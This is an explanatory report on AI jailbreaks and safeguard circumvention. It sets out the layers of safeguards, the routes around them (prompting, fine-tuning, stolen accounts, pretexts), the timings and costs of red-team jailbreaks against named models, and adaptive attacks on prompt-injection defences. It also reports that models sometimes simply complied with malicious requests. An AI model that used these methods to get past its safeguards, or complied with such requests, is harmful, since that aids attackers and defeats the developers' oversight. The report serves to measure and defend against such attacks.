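# Are AI safeguards circumvented over time, and does that raise misuse?

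## What safeguards do and what a misuse rate measures

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text and computer code on request. Some of what they can write would help a criminal, so their developers add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from assisting with cyberattacks, weapons, fraud, abuse and other prohibited uses. Circumvention means getting the prohibited help anyway, and a jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should have blocked. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field, so whoever has one can reuse it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

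Experts can break safeguards, but whether broken safeguards make AI-enabled harm more common is a separate, harder question. A misuse rate is the number of harmful uses of a model per month, year, user, or request. Almost nobody can observe it directly, and the figures that companies and researchers publish usually measure something related, such as a model's test results or the number of accounts a company closed.

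### The layers around a hosted model

Most people use the strongest models over the internet, and the models run on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. Each request therefore passes through several checkpoints on its way in and out. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a full set of these checkpoints for an imaginary developer, and the arrangements real companies have published are much like it.

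Access rules apply before a user sends a prompt. The imaginary developer makes users prove their identity to make it harder for banned users to return under new names. Real developers also use access rules to apply different safeguards to different customers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, vets some organisations by hand and then gives them models without the usual real-time filters, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts that the company assesses as higher-risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests.

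Next, an input classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller AI system, checks the request and blocks it if it looks harmful. Requests that pass go to the model, which the developer has trained to refuse certain kinds of help. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier checks the question and answer together and can stop the answer from reaching the user. Some checks fall between these steps. The trade outlet SC Media reported that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has a stage that screens the model's internal activity for signs of misuse before a classifier takes over.

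Slower monitoring takes place after the conversation, when systems can use more computing power because nobody is waiting for a reply. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company condenses many interactions into summaries, which can reveal abuse that looks innocent one message at a time, and how its penalties range from warnings to account closure. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe suspends a suspicious account, then warns the user, then bans them, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It also retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

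Developers use several layers of safeguards because each layer misses some harmful requests. If three layers each missed one harmful request in five, and their misses were independent, fewer than one in a hundred would get past all three. That assumption is optimistic, though, because a disguise that fools one layer may well fool the next. Tightening a layer also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that the classifiers block on purpose to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. This margin blocks some ordinary programming work, and a jailbreak that only gets requests within the margin through has beaten the safeguard without unlocking much that is dangerous.

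Most of these layers stop working when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download and run. The developer no longer sees the requests, so it cannot ban anyone, and it cannot recall the copies to repair them. Classifiers work only if the person running the model leaves them on. The remaining safeguards are those built in by training, namely the model's tendency to refuse and any gaps in its knowledge where the developer removed dangerous material from the training data. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques remove the refusals cheaply. Gaps in knowledge may be harder to get around, but the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that users can supply the missing knowledge themselves.

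### Four routes around the safeguards

The best-known way to circumvent safeguards is prompting, in which an attacker words a request or a whole conversation so that the classifiers miss it and the model complies. These attacks range from a trick that unlocks a single borderline task to a universal jailbreak.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can weaken or remove the model's refusals. Anyone with the skill can do this to a downloaded model. Some developers also let users fine-tune models they host, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that this access may introduce weaknesses that are hard to mitigate.

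An attacker can evade the access rules without changing the safeguards, by taking over a trusted customer's credentials or posing as a trustworthy customer. The extreme case is stealing the model's weights. Anthropic judged all three unlikely for its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, citing its customer vetting, its monitoring for leaked credentials and the security around its weights.

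The remaining route is a harmless-looking pretext. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, so a filter that looks only at the content will refuse some honest people and let some dishonest ones through. Such requests are common in cybersecurity, where companies hire specialists to break into their own systems. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 notes on Fable 5's classifiers that this work differs from a crime in who does it and under what authorisation. A classifier cannot determine either from the text of a request.

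Developers' records of misuse probably overstate the share that involves prompting, because other routes are harder to detect. Clumsy jailbreak attempts set off classifiers and show up in the developer's logs. But a stolen account looks legitimate for at least a while, and a convincing pretext looks like ordinary work. If someone runs a fine-tuned model on their own machine, the developer can't see how they use it. Some misuse also involves no circumvention at all. The UK AI Security Institute's testers found that models simply answered some malicious requests.

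### Test scores, effort, bypasses and harms

The attack success rate is the share of test attempts that get past a safeguard. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. This is a large improvement, but the tests use a fixed set of requests. Real attackers send a different mix and switch from requests that fail to ones that work, so their success rate may differ.

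The rate also depends on what the testers count as success. Anthropic ran a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind an early version of its classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. All 339 succeeded if one answer is enough, but about 1% did if success requires a universal jailbreak.

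The effort needed to bypass a safeguard is a better measure of deterrence than whether testers succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute tested two models released six months apart. Finding and applying a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes of expert time for one and more than seven hours for the other. A table that records only whether testers succeeded would show the same result for both. But hours of expert work measure only the effort of whoever finds the jailbreak first. If that person posts it online, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes the vulnerability. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks therefore scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from how much work it takes to use.

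Neither number counts real bypasses, the occasions on which actual users got prohibited help. Only the developer can count those on a hosted model, and even the developer may miss them, because a good bypass is one that the classifiers didn't catch. The numbers are even further from measuring the resulting harms. A person who gets an answer may be curious, may be a researcher, or may give up at the next obstacle. The answer may also be poor. For seven of the eight questions in Anthropic's challenge, the answers that got past the classifiers contained less relevant detail on average than an unguarded model's answers, although the testers had little reason to keep improving an answer once it passed. The UK AI Security Institute similarly cautions that a model's compliance in its tests may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could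 use it.

### From attempts to harms

A simple product links these quantities:

harms = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the help causes an attack that would not otherwise have happened

Suppose that in one year people make 10,000 attempts to get prohibited help from a model, and 10% succeed, resulting in 1,000 bypasses. The next year, the developer improves its safeguards and the success rate falls to 5%. But the model has also become more useful and popular, so attempts rise to 40,000 and bypasses to 2,000. If one bypass in fifty causes an extra attack, these attacks double from 20 to 40, even though each attempt is half as likely to succeed.

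Whether misuse appears to rise or fall depends on which rate is quoted. Bypasses per year doubled, while bypasses per attempt fell by half, from 10% to 5%. If the number of users grew from one million to four million over the same period, bypasses per user also halved. All of these figures are correct. The rise in attacks doesn't show that the safeguards were useless, because if 10% of attempts had still succeeded, 40,000 attempts would have produced 4,000 bypasses and 80 attacks.

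The product is a simplification, partly because the number of attempts depends on the safeguards. More people try a jailbreak when it is easy than when it is tedious, and Clymer and colleagues include this response in a full quantitative model. The misuse rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. OpenAI's test counts requests, whereas Clymer and colleagues count projects on which a novice spends more than two weeks. Someone who can try 20 times, with a 5% chance each time and no ban in between, has a 64% chance of getting through at least once if the tries are independent. A determined attacker can therefore have a large chance of success even when the chance per request is small, which is why account bans matter so much.

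Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divide cyber harm into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. AI can raise any of the four. The three-part product leaves out the extra damage that an attack may do with a model's help when it would have happened anyway. They asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on each factor for one type of attack. The experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the size of the damage than about the probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed one. The disagreement is still a problem because safeguard tests help estimate a probability, while the result in the example above depends heavily on the number of attempts, which is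 among the quantities that experts find hardest to estimate.

The last factor in the product depends on uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the other tools available. Researchers can measure it for single tasks. In one UK AI Security Institute study, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The amount of uplift depends on which tools the model is compared with. For its weapons safeguards, Anthropic counts harm relative to the tools that attackers had in 2023, but its jailbreak scale for cybersecurity uses the tools currently available, including other companies' models. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could would have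 been serious then, but would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

In practice, people whom one model blocks move to another model, another tool or an older method, which is called displacement. A safeguard that only displaces people prevents little misuse, and a bypass adds little if they already had an equivalent alternative. When Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that it should not have identified, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same ones. But comparing each model only with its alternatives can hide their combined effect. If five models can all give the same dangerous help and attackers can break every one of them, each adds nothing beyond the other four, yet the five together may have made the attack possible. A developer can judge how urgently to fix one bypass by comparing it with today's tools, but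 measuring whether circumvention as a whole has raised misuse requires a comparison with a world in which every model's safeguards had held.

Displacement also usually sets misusers back, because the alternative may be a weaker model or may take weeks to set up. The UK AI Security Institute bases its case for safeguards on this delay, which it calls an "adaptation buffer". It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay cheap, widespread access to a dangerous capability, giving defenders time to prepare.

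### From harms to known incidents

Harm that has happened can be counted only after three further steps. Somebody must notice the attack, somebody must work out that AI played a part, and whoever knows this must publish it. Some cases are lost at each step. The table continues the invented example and also assumes that investigators get better at recognising AI's involvement in the second year.

| | First year | Second year |
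|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 10% | 5% |
| Bypasses | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Extra attacks (one per 50 bypasses) | 20 | 40 |
| Share that someone notices | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those traced to AI | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those made public | 50% | 50% |
| Known incidents | 1 | 4 |

Known incidents quadruple, actual attacks double, and the chance of a bypass halves. A newspaper reader would see only the bottom row.

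Tracing an attack to AI is probably the weakest of the three steps. A phishing email does not show whether a person or an AI wrote it. A developer may see a prohibited request without learning whether it led to harm, and the victim sees the damage but not the request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, found that AI was contributing to increases in the speed and scale of cyberattacks. It described AI's exact effect on their frequency as unknown, because a rising count could also come from better detection.

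Disclosure is also patchy. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI, and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Where companies don't have to report incidents, the public record depends on what they choose to release, and a company that publishes a lot can look worse than one that publishes nothing.

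### Evidence that would show circumvention raises misuse

The most convincing evidence that circumvention raises misuse would come from a sudden change at a known date, such as a jailbreak that spreads publicly and stops working two weeks later, or a filter that a company switches on or off. A higher attack success rate in the laboratory or a longer list of banned accounts would not be enough to show this. If circumvention does raise misuse, the kind of harm the model helps with should rise after the jailbreak appears and fall after the repair, while other kinds stay level. Researchers would have to count harm the same way throughout and follow blocked users, because a fall on one service may be offset by a rise on another.

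Single cases can help if investigators can link a particular bypass to a particular victim and show that the attacker would have failed without it, for example because the same person had tried before and failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that some of those who steal data and credentials would be unlikely to launch their attacks without AI. That is evidence of uplift, but it is evidence about circumvention only if someone also shows that the attacker got past a safeguard.

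Controlled trials could measure how much a jailbroken model helps people complete a task, which case reports leave vague. They would give similar people the same task with a jailbroken model, a safeguarded model, or no model. If a jailbreak for a popular model stayed public for months and the relevant harm did not change, that would count against the idea that circumvention adds much harm.

These methods work best for harms that are common enough to count, such as fraud or abusive images. Anthropic expected in 2025 that highly effective public jailbreaks of its weapons safeguards would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Comparing days with and without such a jailbreak would be a natural experiment, but attacks with these weapons are too rare for it to show a difference. Anthropic also wrote that real-world statistics cannot provide a basis for estimating this risk. Researchers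 can measure how hard the safeguards are to break and how much the model would help an attacker, but they have to infer the risk of an attack from those measurements.

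## How much effort it takes to break a model: tests by the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI

The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, have measured from outside the AI companies how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards. The Institute counts the hours its own specialists need, while FAR.AI measures the cost in dollars. Both look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many questions rather than just one, because a serious attack requires many answers.

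### Hours of expert time

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute do red-teaming, which means attacking a model with its developer's agreement. They measure how long it takes them to find one attack that makes the model comply with a high share of the harmful requests it should refuse. The jailbreaks they have found also leave the model's abilities largely intact, with answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

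Testers took 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break the other, both times with requests for help with biological misuse, one of the fields that companies defend most heavily. The second test took roughly forty times as long, but it also involved different work. The testers broke the first model with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it. For the second model, they had to develop a new attack. A developer that blocks every published attack can therefore raise the time from minutes to hours in one step, even if inventing a new attack has become only a little harder.

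Part of the fortyfold gap may also reflect differences between companies rather than progress over the six months. The institute did not name the models, and they may come from different companies. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team at the institute runs these tests, said that some recent models took his team about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours, a tenfold difference that depended on the company (Davies, 2025).

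The type of request matters even more. Breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have built extra classifiers for biology that don't protect against misuse in other subjects. The UK AI Security Institute says biology is also easier to defend, because fewer harmless users need the answers that a strict filter blocks. Models with downloadable weights, which a later section covers, take about as little time to break as the poorly defended hosted ones.

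So the largest measured improvement is in a field where attacks are very rare. The institute reports much less progress on fraud, harassment and other common abuse, where a change in the misuse rate would be easiest to see.

### Smarter models are not much harder to break

The institute found that more capable models resisted attacks slightly better on average, with many exceptions. Some researchers had expected jailbreaks to fade as models became clever enough to recognise a manipulative request. The institute tested this with data from its Agent Security Challenge, a public competition run with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked a range of models. It compared how often a selection of those attacks succeeded on each model with the model's score on GPQA, an exam of difficult science questions. A straight-line relationship with GPQA score accounted for less than 10% of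 the differences in robustness between models (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.3).

One competition and one exam are limited evidence, and Davies himself called GPQA a flawed measure of capability. But a later result in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The company switched off the safeguards surrounding GPT-5.6 Sol and attacked the model directly with long, manipulative conversations. Sol resisted them about as well as the less capable GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI treats these results as a rough guide only, because it is still changing the test. It also reports that the full set of cybersecurity safeguards around Sol blocks roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. That improvement seems to come from the added layers, which a company must choose to build and pay for.

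### The tests of 2026

The institute's published 2026 results concern cybersecurity, and the standard of success has become more demanding. Its testers now try to get a model to complete agentic work, a long series of steps using software tools, as well as to give prohibited answers.

According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request the company had supplied, including in agentic settings. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the safeguards before OpenAI changed them.

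Six hours is slightly less than the seven it took to break the better-defended of the two earlier models. This doesn't show that safeguards got worse, because the earlier tests concerned biology. Outside biology, Davies's team had needed about 10 minutes to break the model he described. Six hours for cybersecurity, including agentic work, may be a large improvement on that. But the model, the requests and the standard of success all changed between the tests, so any estimate of the improvement would be a guess.

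OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Human testers at the UK AI Security Institute still found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks worked on long agentic tasks and did not appear to reduce the model's hacking ability. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

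It is less clear how much effort it takes to break Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports the UK AI Security Institute's interim findings on the launch version of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Within a few hours, the testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to agentic work, where it sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long task. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and was modifying the attack in a way it thought might work.

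The institute warned that the two days it spent on Fable 5 don't measure the model's relative robustness and can't be compared directly with its tests of other models, such as the six hours for GPT-5.5. It had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks as it went, so some of the two days went into building its own tools.

### Whether anyone had a universal jailbreak of Fable 5

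Later in June the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 (described in a later section). Anthropic's *Statement on US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) named the UK institute among the model's testers and said that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic repeated on 30 June that nobody had found one. Yet the institute had reported a jailbreak that, within hours, got the model to answer questions across several areas of offensive cybersecurity.

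Both statements can be true, because "universal" has more than one meaning. In its 2025 trends report, the institute calls an attack universal if it works across a range of malicious requests for a given model. The system card for Fable 5 uses the word only for a jailbreak that unblocks most or all cybersecurity tasks at once, and the tasks that Anthropic set its testers ran from a few steps to extended work, such as building ransomware. A jailbreak that gets the model to answer many single questions but stops working partway through a long task might meet the first definition but would not meet the second. The institute never used the word for what it found in Fable 5.

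*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, grades a jailbreak's universality (how many different requests it works on) separately from its depth (whether it works for one reply, a whole conversation or long agentic work). On this scale, the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was both broad and deep. Its jailbreak of Fable 5 was fairly broad for single replies but only partly successful at greater depth.

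Depth matters in practice because a skilled attacker can use single answers and do the rest of the work, while an unskilled one gains most from a model that does the whole job. Anthropic's claim on 30 June is therefore best read as meaning that nobody was known to have unlocked Fable 5 for cybersecurity work in general. It doesn't rule out that people had got prohibited help from the model, and the institute's findings show that its testers had.

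### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Unlike the tests behind the institute's published timings, FAR.AI's were meant to run the same attacks on competing models under nearly the same conditions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four companies' flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI tested Gemini in the week of 29 June 2026 and the other three in the week of 13 July.

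They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half ask for technical information with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed this half. The rest are less technical and openly harmful.

For the attacks, the researchers collected 67 building blocks, most adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. A computer drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand.

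Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the testers narrowed down the attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a field, they tried it on 24 new ones in that field, and if it worked on half of those, on the field's full set of 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the full set, or 54 requests, in one or more fields.

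| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Estimated cost of finding the first, by field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every field |
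| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every field |

On the two weaker models, the expert's attacks were universal far more often than random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with about 6% of the random attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and about 2%. The expert's attacks did well in the same fields as the random ones, so the expert mostly found better ways to exploit the same weaknesses. Random search therefore seems to rank the weaker models' defences fairly, but it greatly understates what a skilled attacker can do.

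None of the 1,500 attacks was universal in biology on any of the four models. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a different impression by saying that a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 drew out harmful information in every field tested. The technical report shows universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 in only four of the five fields.

Filters that stop requests before they reach the model may explain why the biology safeguards held. When Timm and colleagues sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak, Google's systems stopped at least 97% of the biology requests before they reached Gemini, and SpaceXAI's stopped more than 80% of those sent to Grok. Neither company's systems stopped any cybersecurity requests at that stage, although the models themselves refused nearly all of them. Anthropic's systems stopped every request in every field. The UK institute, using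 a quite different method, also found that protection is strongest where a company has built filters for the subject.

Newer models were not always safer. In biology, the expert's attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. But in the other four fields, they included at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3.

FAR.AI used the exercise to create a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily discovered version of these common attacks reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks defences that competitors have already described publicly and put into use. The standard covers only the attacks in the set, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to others. FAR.AI plans to retest as companies release new models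 and to make the standard harder to meet over time.

### What $58 buys

The $58 and $278 are averages that Timm and colleagues calculated by dividing what they spent on attacking each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Their total spending was therefore about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 (63 jailbreaks at $58 each) and about $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 at $278 each).

An attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks, though. One is enough, and the average is a poor guide to what the first one costs. The attacker has to test a promising attack many times to be sure that it is reliable. Many of the 63 may also be small variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a separate estimate, which is roughly a product of three quantities:

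cost of the first jailbreak ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

The estimated cost of finding a first jailbreak is based on a hypothetical attacker who tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then tests the remaining attacks on about 100 requests and stops at the first one that works reliably. The estimate is higher when the successful attacks resemble one another. In cybersecurity, the average cost of a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 was $24, while the estimated cost of the first was $206, more than eight times as much.

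The adjustment for similar attacks is debatable, because someone who draws attacks at random will find a common trick just as often whether it counts as one idea or as ten. The cost estimates also depend heavily on the attacker's method. Without the quick first check, they rise to between $719 and $954 for Grok 4.5 and reach $6,200 for Gemini in cybersecurity. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the dollar estimates.

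The tests found no successful jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the $14,200 is a lower bound based on a statistical rule. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than three in every 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. An attacker would then have to try more than 300 on average to find one that works, and the lower bound is the cost of those attempts. The true cost could be far higher, or no such jailbreak may exist.

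This bound mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. It is $14,200 for both of the strong models and for biology on both of the weak ones, so it doesn't show which is harder to break. It stays the same with or without the quick first check, although that check cuts the other estimates by a factor of five to eleven. An attacker who tested cheaply could probably do the same search for less than $14,200.

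### Mistakes by the automatic grader

The tests produced far too many answers for people to read, so an AI model graded them. It scored each answer on whether the target model had complied, whether the answer addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass all three checks to count as a success.

To check how well this worked, FAR.AI's red-teamers graded 600 answers by hand, then did a second, blind review of every disagreement. The grader had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. Before that review, the figures were 2.9% and 28.5%.

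Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are probably too low, but they argue that the comparison between models still holds because the grader missed similar shares for Grok and Gemini. The misses also make FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak stricter in practice than its stated threshold of three quarters of requests. With these error rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for the grader to score it at 75%.

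The problem is worst in biology, where the grader missed a third of the real jailbreaks. An attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, too low to pass. In cybersecurity, where the grader missed only 11%, an equally successful attack would score 89% and pass. This calculation is rough because it rests on 60 real biology jailbreaks, and the grader may miss fewer answers when they are full and detailed. The grader did pass 10 biology attacks on Grok 4.3, but the clean result in biology is still weaker evidence than the clean results elsewhere.

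The grader's miss rate for the strongest models is unknown. The hand-graded sample included 200 answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model, but none was a real jailbreak, so there were none the grader could have missed.

### Why the two measures disagree

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks of both, some within hours. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's work would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound.

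Part of the explanation is that the institute tested before launch and OpenAI then fixed what the institute had reported, so FAR.AI tested a later version. The larger difference is probably in the attacks. FAR.AI wrote all of its attacks in advance and never changed one in response to what a model did, while the institute's experts adapt theirs as they work. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises after each failure, because running them on this scale would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive methods can work especially well on the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. A later section compares the two kinds of test more fully.

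FAR.AI's prices are therefore most informative when they are low. If an attack can break Grok 4.5 for about $100 without adapting, better methods can only make it cheaper. A high price shows that easy attacks fail against a model, which will stop people who rely on attacks they found online. It doesn't show how long the model would last against a specialist.

The low prices may matter more for the overall level of misuse, because people can switch to a model that is easier to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that security depends heavily on the most weakly defended model within reach. Fable 5's defences do little to stop someone who is content to use Grok 4.5. How much that person loses by switching depends on how good Grok 4.5's answers are, and FAR.AI did not check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate.

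### From professional testers to real attackers

The time it takes to break a model depends on the testers as well as the model. Davies said his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders improve. If the testers became twice as fast in the six months between the two biology tests, the model that took them seven hours to break would have taken 14 at their earlier speed, and the fortyfold gap would understate how much the defences improved. But attackers today can use today's methods, so a model that took seven hours to break in 2025 may take much less time now.

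Automation makes hours of work even harder to interpret. The institute used both manual and automated methods on Fable 5, and an expert who leaves an automated search running overnight may record only a few minutes of work. Skill also varies among professionals. In February 2026 the institute published an automated technique that CNAS calls the strongest jailbreaking approach to date. The security firm Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying it to an Anthropic model with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. According to Anthropic, the firm got some answers to single questions but found no universal jailbreak.

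Testers also have advantages that criminals lack. The institute works with the developers, often before release, and OpenAI gave it the list of requests to try. A bug bounty that Anthropic ran with Gray Swan suggests that access can change a result considerably. Members of the public made about 100,000 attempts on safeguards similar to Fable 5's, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on one simple task, but no universal jailbreak. However, participants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface that paying developers use, or rewind a conversation after the safeguards had blocked it. Anthropic lists both limits as reasons for caution about the result.

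Neither measure includes the time or money an attacker would lose by getting caught. FAR.AI's formula includes only the price of the model's input and output text, but the whole exercise took several hundred thousand prompts. A criminal who sent even a small fraction of those from one account would give the developer many chances to detect the abuse, and might have to keep replacing banned accounts. Real attackers may need more time and money than the tests suggest, at least on services that monitor for abuse.

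A novice's situation differs even more from the test conditions. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one its experts built. FAR.AI's $58 figure applies to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which the report's eleven technical contributors did not have to buy. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone without such tools, their figures show how hard models are to break relative to one another, not what an attack would actually cost. A novice would also struggle to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, which would make it hard to know whether a jailbreak has worked.

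Published attacks spare a novice some of this work. According to FAR.AI's launch post, a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes of searching the web. Finished attacks are harder to find because developers block widely shared prompts. FAR.AI had to rework most of what it found.

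## Defences tested against attackers who adapt

Fixed attacks like FAR.AI's don't show what a real attacker could do by revising a failed attempt, and they also become outdated. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that the jailbreaks on fixed lists worked against earlier models when researchers published them. Developers can block those prompts or train a new model on them. The new model then gets an excellent score, although it may be no better at resisting new prompts.

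In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker sends an attempt to the defended system, looks at the result, keeps the most promising versions, revises them and tries again. This continues until an attack works or the attacker has used up a set budget, such as 800 queries. Success rates are hard to interpret without knowing that budget.

### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

Nasr and colleagues, who include staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

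For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to beat it. One program uses the model's internal values to calculate which changes to the text would help the attack. Another trains an attacking language model by rewarding it for progress. A third searches by keeping a pool of attempts and having a language model rewrite the best ones. The researchers also ran an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, which more than 500 people entered.

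Only two of the 12 defences target jailbreaks. One adds a safety instruction to the conversation, and the other trains the model on examples of attacks. Adaptive attacks beat them 98% and 100% of the time. The other ten target prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material such as an email so that someone else's AI assistant follows them. These ten results show how adaptive attacks affect a defence's test score, but they bear on misuse only indirectly, because the user is the victim rather than the attacker, as in a jailbreak.

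The table gives attack success rates for seven of the prompt-injection defences, each protecting two different models.

| Defence | Type | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Added instructions | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Added instructions | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
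| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | Second, hidden run of the model | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted the fixed attack every time, but the search program's attacks succeeded in 75% of cases.

The underlying model mattered more than most of the defences. GPT-5 Mini on its own resisted adaptive attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with six of the seven defences, so the headline figure of more than 90% depends partly on the choice of model. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this. PIGuard gave Gemini the most protection, but Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with that filter, compared with 74% without it.

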